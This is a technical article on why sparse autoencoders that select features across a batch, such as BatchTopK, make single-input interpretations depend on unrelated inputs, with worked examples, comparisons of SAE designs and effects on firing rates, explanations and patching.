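# Batch Dependence in Neural Network Inference and Why Interpretability Tools Should Avoid It

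## Batches, sparse autoencoders and what batch dependence means

A neural network is batch dependent at inference (when it is used after training) if its output for one input changes with the other inputs in the batch, the set of inputs it processes together. Most users assume that a trained network behaves like a mathematical function, with one output per input, and for most purposes this is close enough. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a network, relies on this assumption more heavily because many of its claims concern single inputs, such as the claim that a certain component is active on a certain word. If the component's activity depends on which unrelated sentences are in the batch, that claim can be true in one batch and false in another. The problem became practical with sparse autoencoders, a standard interpretability tool, because one variety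 determines what is active by comparing values across a whole training batch.

### Why networks run in batches

Training a network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that define it, in many small steps that should each lower the average error over the training data. Computing that average over millions of examples before every step would be too slow. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) describes the usual solution, which is to use the gradient (the direction of adjustment) over a small batch to estimate the gradient over the full training set. The estimate improves as the batch grows. Processors also work in parallel, so one pass over m examples can take much less time than m passes over one example each.

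At inference the weights no longer change and there is no gradient to estimate, so inputs are batched only for speed. Batching is faster mostly because of memory traffic. According to *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of How To Scale Your Model, an online guide to running large models, multiplying the vectors for B tokens (words or pieces of words), each of width D, by a D × F weight matrix takes 2BDF arithmetic operations. At two bytes per number, it also moves 2BD + 2DF + 2BF bytes. When D and F are in the many thousands and B is small, the weights account for nearly all of that traffic, so the processor performs about B operations for each byte it fetches. Google's TPU v5e chip can perform about 240 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so with fewer than 240 tokens in the batch, it spends part of its time waiting for data.

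A chatbot produces its answer one token at a time, so a server can fill such a batch only by combining requests from many users. The requests in the batch keep changing because serving software adds new ones and removes finished ones between steps, as Zhao, Yang and colleagues describe in *CoRun* (2026).

In training, the output for a single example matters only through its contribution to an average used to update the weights. At inference, that individual output is the result we want. Ioffe and Szegedy's batch normalization makes each example's output depend on the others in its batch during training, but they wanted this dependence to end once training was over: "we want the output to depend only on the input, deterministically".

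### Sparse autoencoders

Inside a language model, every token of a text has an activation vector at every layer: a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that carries what the model has computed about that token so far. The individual numbers are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite the vector as a sum of a few learned directions, drawn from a very large stock, in the hope that each direction corresponds to one recognizable concept. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, define it by two equations, an encoder and a decoder:

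$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here x is the activation vector, and f(x) has one entry for each feature. A feature, which many papers call a latent, is a hidden unit of the SAE together with its direction. An SAE has far more features than x has entries. The SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained on Google's Gemma 2 9B have about 131,000 features each, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 16 million, trained on activations from GPT-4.

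The encoder multiplies x by the matrix W<sub>enc</sub> and adds b<sub>enc</sub>, which gives one number per feature, called the feature's pre-activation. The activation function σ then sets most of these numbers to zero, and the features with nonzero values are active on this input. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction, a column of W<sub>dec</sub>, by the feature's value, then sums the results and adds the constant vector b<sub>dec</sub> to get the reconstruction x̂. The reconstruction error is the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖². Researchers use L0 to mean both the number of active features on a single input and the average of that number over many inputs. For a given method and number of features, a lower L0 usually means a larger error.

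To find out what a feature stands for, researchers collect inputs on which it is strongly active and look for what they have in common, a step that Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note is now often automated. So the output of σ is the raw data of the method, and the choice of σ matters a good deal. Writing z for the vector of pre-activations and z<sub>i</sub> for the entry of feature i, three common rules are:

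$$\text{ReLU}(z)_i = \max(0, z_i)$$

$$\text{TopK}(z)_i = z_i \ \text{ if } z_i \ge \tau_k(z), \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$\text{JumpReLU}(z)_i = z_i \ \text{ if } z_i > \theta_i, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

In the TopK rule, τ<sub>k</sub>(z) is the k-th largest entry of z, following the notation in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). In JumpReLU, θ<sub>i</sub> is a positive constant that the SAE learns for feature i in training. Suppose an input has pre-activations 2.0, 1.1, 0.4 and −0.3. ReLU keeps the first three. TopK with k = 2 keeps 2.0 and 1.1. JumpReLU with every θ<sub>i</sub> set to 1.5 keeps only 2.0.

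ReLU lets every weak positive value through, so training includes a penalty on the total size of the feature values. That penalty also shrinks the values of features that are present. TopK needs no penalty. As Gao and colleagues point out, it lets the researcher set L0 directly, but it gives every input the same number of features, k, however much or little the input contains. JumpReLU allows L0 to vary from input to input and leaves values above the threshold unchanged, but reaching a particular average L0 takes some tuning.

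Under ReLU and JumpReLU, whether a feature is active depends on its own pre-activation and a constant. Under TopK, it also depends on the other features of the same input. None of the three rules depends on other inputs. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active features across a whole batch during training, so whether a feature is active for one input can depend on the other inputs in the batch.

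### The formal definition

The notation f(x; B) denotes a tool's output on input x when x is in batch B. For an SAE, this output is the vector of feature values. The tool is batch invariant if f(x; B) = f(x; B′) for all admissible batches B and B′ that contain x, and batch dependent otherwise. The shorter notation f(x) is valid only if the tool is batch invariant.

What "admissible" should mean is clearest in Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, who study GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication on a graphics processor. For each x they consider the set C(x) of batch contexts that leave x and the intended computation unchanged while the size of the batch, its other members and the position of x in it may vary. Write K(x; c) for the output that a kernel K returns for x in context c, wherever in the batch x happens to sit. The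 kernel is batch invariant if, for every x, this output is the same in all of the contexts:

$$K(x; c) = K(x; c') \quad \text{for all } c, c' \in C(x)$$

Hardware and software are held fixed, so a difference between two models of graphics chip does not count. The results must match bit for bit, which is a demanding standard. *Numerical accuracy* (2021), a page in the PyTorch documentation, warns that the first result of a batched matrix multiplication may not be bitwise identical to the result of the same multiplication done on its own.

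Restricting C(x) to one kind of change gives a narrower property. A researcher can test dependence on batch size by adding or removing inputs, on the other inputs by replacing them without changing their number, and on position by moving x to another slot among the same inputs. Zhao and colleagues define position invariance separately as F(PX) = P F(X) for every permutation P at a fixed batch shape, so reordering the inputs only reorders the outputs. Batch invariance implies position invariance, but the converse is false. For example, the standard matrix-multiplication kernels in their serving system were position invariant but not batch invariant.

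That finding is specific to those kernels and does not hold for all matrix multiplication. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (Kasa, Kasa and Negi, 2026) tested text classifiers under many serving conditions and found that just moving a text to a different row of the batch shifted raw scores by about 10⁻⁵ on a GPU.

### Structural and numerical dependence

Batch dependence is structural when it comes from the computation itself and would remain even with perfect arithmetic. For example, suppose a layer subtracts the batch's mean from every input. An input of 3 becomes 3 − 2 = 1 if the only other input in the batch is 1, and 3 − 4 = −1 if the only other input is 5. Shuffling the batch doesn't change its mean, so a test that only reorders inputs would miss this dependence.

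Numerical dependence comes from rounding alone. A floating-point number, the usual machine format for decimals, holds a limited number of digits, so each addition rounds its result and the order of additions can change the total. In an example adapted from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the numbers 10²⁰, 0, −10²⁰ and 0.1 have an exact sum of 0.1. Adding them from left to right gives 0.1, because the two huge numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. Adding the first two and the last two separately, then combining the results, gives 0, because −10²⁰ + 0.1 rounds to −10²⁰.

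The batch affects which of those two orders a kernel uses. In an illustration from Zhao and colleagues, a kernel that receives a single row of four numbers splits it between two processing units to keep both busy, and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When it receives four rows, it can keep both units busy by giving each one whole rows, so each unit adds a + b + c + d in sequence. The row above would total 0 if processed alone and 0.1 if processed with three others. These numbers were chosen to exaggerate the effect; ordinarily the two totals differ only in their last few bits. The discrepancy is not random. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, multiplied the same two matrices a thousand times on a GPU and got identical bits every time.

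In the averaging layer, the output for x depends on the values of the neighbouring inputs, whereas in the summation example it depends only on their number. Kasa and colleagues observed the second case directly when they replaced a text's neighbours, kept the batch's dimensions fixed, and got exactly the same bits from ordinary floating-point execution. Swapping the neighbours at a fixed shape is therefore a useful first diagnostic, since a change in the output suggests a structural cause.

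Numerical and structural dependence also need different remedies. Engineers can remove numerical dependence by making the order of operations the same in every batch. A growing literature on language-model serving takes this approach, but its guarantees assume that there is no structural dependence. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) write an output as y = F(x, s; M, D, T; B), where x is the prompt, s the random seed, M the model, D the deployment, T some fixed settings and B the state of the batch. They require y to stay the same for all B, and they assume that each output is mathematically a function of its own input. An SAE that selects features across a batch violates that assumption, so running it on perfectly batch-invariant kernels would not make it any less dependent on the other inputs in the batch.

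Kasa and colleagues use "structural" more narrowly, for a serving condition that changes the input as the model represents it, and they class everything else as numerical. Their main structural case is padding. To process texts of different lengths together, software pads the shorter ones with blank tokens, and some models count token positions from the start of the padded row. A five-token text then occupies positions 0 to 4 on its own but positions 7 to 11 when batched with a twelve-token text, so the model receives a different input. In their experiments, changing only the padded length changed about 10% of predicted labels. Padding is also structural in the wider sense used here, since exact arithmetic would not remove its effect.

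8-bit quantization is classified differently under the two usages. It saves memory and time by rounding values to a coarse grid, and some systems set the grid's spacing from the whole batch. If the largest value in the batch is 1.27, the spacing is 0.01 and an activation of 0.337 becomes 0.34. If another input in the batch contains 12.7, the spacing grows to 0.1 and the same activation becomes 0.3. Kasa and colleagues call this a numerical effect because the text's representation on entry is unchanged. Under the definition used here it is structural, because the spacing would depend on the other inputs even if it were computed exactly.

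### Random sampling and attention

Random sampling can make a language model's output vary in a way that looks like batch dependence but has a different cause. At each step, the model outputs a probability for every possible next token, and software usually draws one at random. Asking a chatbot the same question twice can therefore produce different answers even if each request runs alone. Fixing the random seed or always taking the most probable token removes this variation but not batch dependence. Sampling can itself depend on the batch if a server ties its random-number generator to a batch slot, because a request that moves to another slot then receives different random numbers. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by tying the generator to the request. An SAE does no random sampling at inference, so sampling cannot explain a change in its features on a given activation vector.

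A language model uses attention to combine information across the tokens of one text, and in the usual design each token draws only on the tokens before it. A token's activation vector should depend on this context, which is part of the input. For example, the vector for "bank" after "river" should differ from the vector for "bank" after "savings".

Where the input ends depends partly on how the system is set up. *JevBench* (2026), a test suite for models that answer sets of questions with probabilities, includes one model, OpenThai-SystemOne, whose software joins all the questions in a request into a single sequence. Each answer then depends on the questions before it. When the order of the questions was reversed, answers stayed consistent in only 13% of tests, but adding or removing questions at the end never affected the earlier answers. The network is processing one long input and attention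 is working as designed, but a user who thought of the questions as a batch could reasonably call this batch dependence.

The boundary is sharper for an SAE because its input is a single activation vector, which already contains whatever the earlier words of the text contributed. Two tokens from the same sentence enter the SAE as separate members of a batch. If one token's vector changes the other's features inside the SAE, that influence comes from the batching rather than the sentence.

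## How BatchTopK makes features compete across a batch

BatchTopK changes one step of the TopK method. TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input, while BatchTopK pools the pre-activations of all n inputs in a training batch and keeps the n × k largest. The average number of active features per input is still k, but one input can have more if others have fewer.

### One training step

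For an SAE with m features, a training step starts with n activation vectors, and the encoder turns each one into m pre-activations. In the version that *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes, a ReLU first sets the negative values to zero, and the n rows of m numbers then become a single list of length n × m. The software keeps the n × k largest entries unchanged and sets the rest to zero. This selection is the only step in which the inputs affect each other. The software then splits the list back into n rows, and the decoder reconstructs each input from its own row.

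The weights then change so as to reduce this loss, where X is the whole batch and X̂ its reconstruction:

$$\mathcal{L}(X) = \|X - \hat{X}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

As in TopK, there is no penalty on the size of the feature values. The auxiliary term is there because selecting by size can leave some features permanently inactive. A feature that never ranks among the largest doesn't affect the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient to change it. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it has not been active for 10 million tokens, and they found that up to 90% of features died without countermeasures. Bussmann and colleagues adopted their remedy, which trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. It computes the leftover error e = x − x̂, builds an approximation ê of that error from the dead features with the largest pre-activations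 (usually 512), and adds ‖e − ê‖² to the loss with a small weight α, usually 1/32.

With 4,096 inputs, 12,288 features and k = 32, BatchTopK keeps 131,072 values from a pool of about 50 million. In *Prof-K*, Dziarmaga, Struski and colleagues (2026) trained much bigger BatchTopK SAEs on GPT-2 XL, with pools of 270 million to 2.1 billion values, and found that PyTorch's standard selection routine took between 18% and 25% of each training step. Their faster routine estimates a provisional cutoff from a small random sample, discards everything below it and runs an exact selection on the rest. It returns the same values as the standard routine and made whole training steps 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

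### The batch cutoff

That shortcut works because keeping the n × k largest values is the same as keeping every value that reaches a certain level. Write Z for the n × m table of pre-activations and c(Z) for the (n × k)-th largest number anywhere in it. Ties aside, the rule is then, in the form that *VFUSE* (2026) also uses:

$$\text{BatchTopK}(Z)_{ij} = z_{ij} \ \text{ if } z_{ij} \ge c(Z), \text{ otherwise } 0$$

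c(Z) is the batch cutoff. TopK sets each input's cutoff from that input's own row, but in BatchTopK any input in the batch can move the cutoff for all of them. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference in terms of constrained optimization, where a limit on a resource acts like a penalty on each unit used. TopK has a separate penalty for each input, while BatchTopK has one penalty for the whole batch.

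Suppose an SAE has four features and k = 2, and each batch contains two tokens, so BatchTopK keeps four values in total. Token A has pre-activations 5.0, 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4 for features 1 to 4, and token B has 4.0, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The four largest values are 5.0, 4.0, 3.0 and 1.2, so the cutoff is 1.2 and A has three active features. If B is replaced with token C, whose pre-activations are 6.0, 4.5, 2.5 and 2.0, the four largest values are 6.0, 5.0, 4.5 and 3.0. The cutoff rises to 3.0, and A has only two active features even though its pre-activations are the same.

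| Batch | Batch cutoff | Values kept for A | Values kept for the other token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 3.0 | 5.0, 3.0 | none |
| A with B | 1.2 | 5.0, 3.0, 1.2 | 4.0 |
| A with C | 3.0 | 5.0, 3.0 | 6.0, 4.5 |

Each token adds two slots to the batch, so a pair of tokens has four. B has only one large value, so A gets three slots when paired with B. C fills both of its own slots, which leaves A with two. A neighbour with four values above 5.0 would leave A with no active features, and one with nothing above 0.4 would leave A with all four slots. In a batch of one, BatchTopK is identical to TopK, so A keeps its two largest values.

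This is structural dependence, since the selection involves only comparisons. The other inputs affect A only through a single number, the cutoff. They can switch A's features on or off, but they cannot change the value of a feature that stays on, so feature 1 has the value 5.0 whether A is batched with B or C. As the cutoff rises, A's features always drop out in order from weakest to strongest. Larger values elsewhere in the batch can raise the cutoff but never lower it, and shuffling the batch does not change it.

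The choice also affects what the SAE learns. When feature 3 falls below the cutoff on token A, it doesn't contribute to A's reconstruction, so the main term of the loss produces no gradient from A for that feature's weights. In a training step that pairs A with B, feature 3 makes the cutoff on A, and its weights do get a gradient from A.

### Why share the slots

Designers accepted the coupling so that the number of active features could vary from token to token. Gao and colleagues had already listed as a limitation of their TopK method that forcing every token to use exactly k features is "likely suboptimal", and said the constraint would ideally apply to the average L0. BatchTopK applies it to the average over a batch.

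In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) independently arrived at nearly the same rule as BatchTopK and called it Mutual Choice. He treats each pairing of a token with an active feature as a unit of a scarce resource. Each batch has M units, which should go where they most reduce the total reconstruction error. TopK adds the condition that no token gets more than k units, and Mutual Choice drops that condition. Feature Choice instead limits the number of tokens per feature, which makes every feature active somewhere in every batch and leaves none dead.

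BatchTopK can reduce reconstruction error by dividing the active features unevenly between tokens. Suppose the features' directions are perpendicular and of unit length, and each pre-activation measures exactly how much of its direction the input contains. Dropping a value v then adds v² to the squared error. For tokens A and B, TopK drops 1.2 and 0.4 from A and 0.5 and 0.2 from B, for a total squared error of 1.89. BatchTopK keeps A's 1.2 and drops B's 0.9 instead, which lowers the total to 1.26 with the same four active features. Under these assumptions, keeping the n × k largest values minimizes the total squared error for that number of active features.

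Real SAEs do not meet the assumptions. They have too many features for all the directions to be perpendicular, so ranking by size is only a rule of thumb. Ayonrinde calls it the Monotonic Importance Heuristic and notes two ways it can fail. A small value may matter a great deal in some contexts, and features may have different natural scales, so that 1.2 is a strong response for one feature and a weak one for another. TopK relies on the same heuristic within each input. JumpReLU relies on it less, because each feature has its own threshold and is not compared with the others.

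BatchTopK also compares inputs with each other, so the length of an activation vector matters. If the SAE's bias terms are zero, doubling an activation vector doubles all of its pre-activations. TopK would still select the same features, but BatchTopK would tend to give that input more slots, whether or not it contains more features. Ayonrinde scaled every input to the same length before training, which removes this advantage. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which includes BatchTopK among the four designs it compares, uses a looser safeguard, filtering out activations more than ten times the reference length.

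### The 2024 experiments

Bussmann and colleagues tested BatchTopK on activations from layer 8 of OpenAI's GPT-2 Small and layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. They trained each SAE on one billion tokens of web text, cut into sequences of at most 128 tokens. Each batch held 4,096 tokens, so training took about 244,000 steps. They set k to 16, 32 and 64. The GPT-2 SAEs had between 3,072 and 24,576 features, and the Gemma SAEs had 16,384.

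They measured the reconstruction error, normalized so that results are comparable. They also replaced the original activation with the reconstruction and measured how much worse the language model became at predicting the next token. This second measure matters because a reconstruction can be close to the original overall and still lack something the model uses.

With an average of 32 active features (k = 32), BatchTopK had a lower reconstruction error than TopK and worsened predictions less on both models. On GPT-2, this held for most of the total feature counts tested. BatchTopK also did better at the other values of k.

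The comparison with JumpReLU was more mixed. On GPT-2 Small, BatchTopK did better on both measures at every level of sparsity. On Gemma 2 2B, it had lower reconstruction error at k = 16, 32 and 64, but it beat JumpReLU on prediction only at k = 16. JumpReLU's separate thresholds might explain this, if they preserve small values that matter for prediction, but the experiment was not designed to test this. It covered one layer of one larger model, and a difference between two methods there could have many causes. In every case, BatchTopK, like TopK, needed no tuning to reach a chosen L0.

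Bussmann and colleagues also found that the SAE activated a single feature on some inputs and more than 80 on others. Many of the inputs with very few active features were the special token that marks the start of a text. Its activation vector contains little information because nothing precedes the token, but TopK would still activate k features on it.

The start token is a good illustration but probably accounts for only a small part of the gain. At k = 32, cutting it from 32 features to one frees 31 slots in a 128-token sequence, or about a quarter of a slot for each other token. Most of the benefit presumably comes from differences among ordinary tokens. Some later training setups do not have this saving. For example, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* removes start tokens before training.

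None of these measurements shows that the features themselves are better. Bussmann and colleagues did not assess interpretability directly, and expected it to be similar to TopK's because the designs are so alike. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built artificial data from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained a BatchTopK SAE with L0 set to 5. Its mean squared error was 2.73, while an SAE they built by hand from the 50 correct directions had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. The trained SAE did better by blending features that tend to occur together, so that each active unit represented several of them. An SAE can therefore get a lower error at a fixed L0 by learning the wrong features, at least when L0 is below the true number. This problem applies to TopK and JumpReLU as much as to BatchTopK, and it weakens all comparisons of error at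 a fixed L0.

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) later gave a more direct comparison by generating data from 16,384 known artificial features, some of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. It scored each SAE feature on how well it detected the artificial feature it matched best. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored almost the same when L0 was 20 or 25. The Matryoshka variant of BatchTopK did better than both. It also selects across the batch, but its training requires small subsets of the features to reconstruct the input on their own. Its score still peaked at about 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.97 for simple classifiers trained on the correct answers.

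BatchTopK remains in common use. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) focuses on BatchTopK and JumpReLU because both are popular and perform as well as the best designs on SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs.

### The activation lottery

In *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that competition across the batch favours the wrong features. A feature that activates rarely but very strongly will always win a slot when it does, while one with moderate values on many inputs may keep falling just short of the cutoff. They call this an "activation lottery" and suspect that the steadier features are often more informative.

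Rare features could plausibly crowd out steady ones under BatchTopK, but each selected value takes up only one slot, however large it is. A pre-activation of 100 displaces no more values than one that barely reaches the cutoff. Crowding out can therefore happen on a large scale only if there are many rare features, so that a good number happen to be strong in any given batch. That could well be the case with tens of thousands of features.

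Oozeer and colleagues' remedy, Sampled-SAE, adds a stage before the usual selection. It scores every feature based on its pre-activations across the batch, and only the k × ℓ features with the highest scores may compete for slots. As ℓ grows, this pool expands until it contains every feature and the method becomes ordinary BatchTopK. They tried four scores: the L2 norm of a feature's pre-activations across the batch, the square of that norm, an entropy measure of how the feature's activity is spread over the batch, and a random choice as a control.

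The first two scores pick the same candidates because squaring positive numbers does not change their ranking, so their similar results do not count as independent confirmation. The L2 norm also does not reliably prefer steady features. As an example of this preference, Oozeer and colleagues say that a feature with the value 10 on half of the inputs scores higher than one with the value 100 on 5% of them. But over 100 inputs, the squares add up to 5,000 for the steady feature and 50,000 for the rare one, so the rare one scores higher.

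They trained the SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, with 65,536 features, k = 60 and batches of 4,096 tokens. To test how well the features isolate known concepts, they trained simple classifiers that could use only a few features each. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy for BatchTopK and for Sampled-SAE with the L2 score and ℓ = 5, which allows 300 candidates per batch.

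| Features available to the classifier | BatchTopK | Sampled-SAE (L2, ℓ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 74.3% |
| 2 | 76.2% | 76.1% |
| 5 | 80.2% | 85.1% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 85.6% |

Sampled-SAE did clearly better with one feature or five, and slightly worse with ten. It also reduced feature absorption, a fault in which a general feature fails to activate wherever a more specific one is active. For example, a feature for animals might not activate on dogs. But Sampled-SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately, leaving 4.7% of their variance unexplained, against 2.5% for BatchTopK. That is nearly double, though Oozeer and colleagues describe such increases as modest.

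They also report that the L2 versions had two to three times as many features active on more than 10% of tokens, and take this as evidence that BatchTopK underuses such features. Some of the increase comes from having fewer candidates. When 300 candidates share 60 slots per token, the average candidate is active on 20% of the batch's tokens, compared with about 0.09% when all 65,536 features share those slots. A small pool therefore produces frequently active features whether or not they are the informative ones that BatchTopK had kept from activating.

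BatchTopK did better on other measures. Its features scored 0.887 on an automated test of interpretability, against 0.821 to 0.868 for the versions of Sampled-SAE with a much larger pool (ℓ = 100). Its features were also more reproducible, though reproducibility was low for both methods. When the researchers repeated training from different random starting points and matched each feature to its closest counterpart, the average similarity was 0.277 for BatchTopK and between 0.157 and 0.179 for Sampled-SAE.

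Oozeer and colleagues tried to test the lottery directly, but the experiment did not work. They generated artificial data from 1,024 known features, divided into four groups by whether they were rare or common and strong or weak, and planned to count how many from each group BatchTopK and Sampled-SAE recovered. If the lottery is real, BatchTopK should miss common, weak features that Sampled-SAE finds. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance, but the Sampled-SAEs trained so poorly that the researchers postponed the count until they could fix the instability. The lottery therefore remains a reasonable hypothesis about BatchTopK. The Pythia results show that restricting the candidates changes the features, sometimes for the better, but they do not show that rare, strong features were the original problem.

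The remedy increases batch dependence because the other inputs now influence selection twice, first through the pool of candidates and then through the cutoff. Suppose token A, with values 5.0, 3.0, 1.2 and 0.4, shares a batch with a token D, with values 0, 0, 6.0 and 6.0. Ordinary BatchTopK with k = 2 keeps A's 5.0 and 3.0 and both of D's large values. Sampled-SAE with ℓ = 1 first picks two candidate features by L2 norm. Features 3 and 4 score 6.1 and 6.0, while features 1 and 2 score 5.0 and 3.0, so only features 3 and 4 can compete, and token A keeps its two weakest features instead of its two strongest.

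This cannot happen under BatchTopK alone, because a token's active features are always its strongest ones. When it does happen, a fixed threshold, which can replace the batch cutoff at inference, would not reproduce the selection made in training, because no single threshold keeps 1.2 and 0.4 while rejecting 5.0 and 3.0. Oozeer and colleagues list reliance on batch-level statistics as a limitation of the method.

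## What batch-dependent features do to interpretation

A researcher who writes "this feature fires on legal text" is treating the feature as a function of the model's activation vector: the same vector should always give the same answer. Selecting features across a batch undermines this in a way that a short argument makes explicit:

1. An explanation of a feature describes a function from an activation vector to the feature's activity.
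2. Under batch selection no such function exists, because the same vector can make the feature active in one batch and inactive in another.
3. The explanation therefore omits a variable, the batch cutoff, and holds only for some of its values.

### Features as functions of the input

In this field, features are functions of the input almost by definition. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) describes them as "functions recognizing specific input properties", and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes them as "interpretable properties of the input computed by the model". In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues were less sure and considered three working definitions: any function of the input, a human-understandable concept in the input, and a property of the input that a large enough network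 would reliably devote a neuron to. They thought the first was too broad because it would count an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" as a feature. But all three refer to the input, which does not include unrelated texts in the same batch.

Causal abstraction, a method for testing whether a network implements some simpler algorithm, relies on a stricter form of the same assumption. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) pairs each variable X of the algorithm with a set of network variables and a function τ<sub>X</sub> that converts their values into the value of X. Suppose X is "this is legal text" and τ<sub>X</sub> returns true whenever a certain SAE feature is active. Under batch selection, the same activation vector could make X true in one batch and false in another.

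The second premise follows from the selection rule. The pre-activation z<sub>i</sub>(x) of feature i depends only on the input x, but it must reach a cutoff c(B) that depends on the whole batch B.

Batch dependence doesn't make a feature meaningless. Its direction and pre-activation don't depend on the batch, so a claim such as "this feature's pre-activation is high on legal text" stays true in every batch. But such claims aren't enough, because an SAE is supposed to list the few features present on a token, and turning pre-activations into a list requires a cutoff.

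Averaging over batches is another possible repair. For batches drawn at random from some collection, the probability that c(B) is at most z<sub>i</sub>(x) is also a function of x. But this probability changes with the collection, and the decoder receives either the full value or zero, not the probability.

### From "a bit icky" to standard practice

When Bussmann and colleagues first described BatchTopK in 2024, they called it "a bit icky" for features at inference to depend on the rest of the batch. In their paper, they described this as "a dependency between the activations for the samples in a batch" and used a fixed threshold at inference to remove it.

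Later authors mostly adopted the fix and explained it briefly. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a global threshold for "consistent behavior independent of the batch". In the practical guide *Training SAEs*, Stevens (2025) says that one must learn a threshold "to prevent within-batch effects". Barez and colleagues explain in their survey of the field that the threshold stops an input's activations from depending on the rest of the batch. The SAELens library saves every trained BatchTopK SAE as a JumpReLU SAE. According to Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, part of the library's documentation, this means users don't have to supply a batch and the SAE works consistently at any batch size.

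This broad consensus rests more on the logic of the rule than on measurements of how badly interpretations go wrong. It also doesn't guarantee that an analysis avoids batch selection. Kempner Institute's *Batch TopK SAE* documents another library, in which the threshold takes over only after the user switches the SAE to evaluation mode. Stevens's example code requires the same switch. If the user forgets it, Stevens's code keeps selecting across the batch and updates its stored threshold from every batch it encodes, so the analysis data gradually alter the SAE.

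The effects on common procedures described below are deductions from the selection rule, except where a measurement is given.

### Examples, firing rates and automated explanations

Collecting a feature's top-activating examples, the inputs on which its value is largest, is fairly safe because the largest values are the last to drop out when the cutoff rises. But a token with a value of 2.0 may still be missing from the list because it shared a batch with many large values, while a token with a value of 1.5 appears because its batch had fewer. If a feature's highest values are only slightly above a typical cutoff, the missing tokens could include its strongest examples.

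Firing rates are more susceptible to batch effects because they count weak and strong activations equally. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model uses more features on medical papers than on weather reports, and encodes the two collections in separate batches. BatchTopK keeps n × k values in every batch regardless of its content, so the average L0 will be k for both collections. Batching can also distort the rates of single features. If medical papers produce larger pre-activations overall, their cutoff will be higher, and a feature with a value of 1.5 in both collections may seem to occur only in the weather reports.

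Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, ran into this problem when measuring how often pairs of features are active on the same token. He wrote that a batch-dependent decision is "unsuitable for accumulating reproducible per-token co-occurrence statistics". He therefore gave each feature a fixed threshold, chosen on 5 million tokens to match the feature's firing rate under BatchTopK, and counted co-occurrences over another 35 million tokens with these thresholds.

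His measure was the φ coefficient, which is zero when two features occur together exactly as often as chance predicts. A moving cutoff can raise φ for features that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose each of two features has a borderline pre-activation on a random 20% of tokens, independently of the other, and is far below the cutoff elsewhere. In half of the batches the cutoff is low enough to admit the borderline values, and in the other half it excludes them. Each feature is then active on 10% of tokens. Both are active on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 2% of tokens, where chance predicts 1%, so

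$$\varphi = \frac{0.02 - 0.10 \times 0.10}{0.10 \times 0.90} \approx 0.11$$

If the cutoff were constant and admitted the borderline values, φ would be zero. Real cutoffs probably don't vary the way they do in this example, and the example exaggerates the effect. But the quantities of interest are small. Levinson's baseline SAE had an average |φ| of about 0.0023, and he reported reducing it by 0.00017 as an improvement.

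These errors also affect automated explanation. In the procedure that Oozeer and colleagues used, a language model reads some activating examples and writes a description of the feature. A language-model judge then uses only the description to predict which texts in a new set activate the feature. The set contains texts that activate it at various strengths and controls that don't, and the predictions are scored against the SAE's activations. If the batches used for scoring have a higher cutoff than those used to collect the examples, some weakly activating texts are labeled inactive, and the judge's correct predictions for them are marked wrong. With 50 activating texts and 50 controls, mislabeling five of the weakest activating texts would limit a perfect description to a score of 95%. Such an error matters most when the SAEs being compared have similar scores, and less if it affects all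 of them equally.

Levinson's scoring method, called fuzzing, should be less sensitive to the cutoff. It replaces the most strongly activating tokens of an example with random ones, and the judge has to pick out the original. The SAE only has to identify the strongest tokens, which rarely depend on the cutoff.

### Ablation, patching and gradients

Researchers intervene on features to test whether they matter to the model's behaviour. They may ablate a feature (set it to zero) or patch an activation (replace it with one from another run). Patching experiments often process an original prompt and an altered one together. Suppose k = 1 and a batch has two tokens from separate prompts. Token P has pre-activations 3.0 and 2.0, and token Q has 4.0 and 1.0. BatchTopK keeps the two largest values in the batch, 4.0 and 3.0. If the researcher then patches Q and its values fall to 1.5 and 1.0, the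 two largest values become 3.0 and 2.0, both in P. Patching Q has switched on a second feature in P, even though the researcher didn't change P's prompt. If the researcher feeds the SAE's reconstructions back into the language model, the model's predictions for P can change too.

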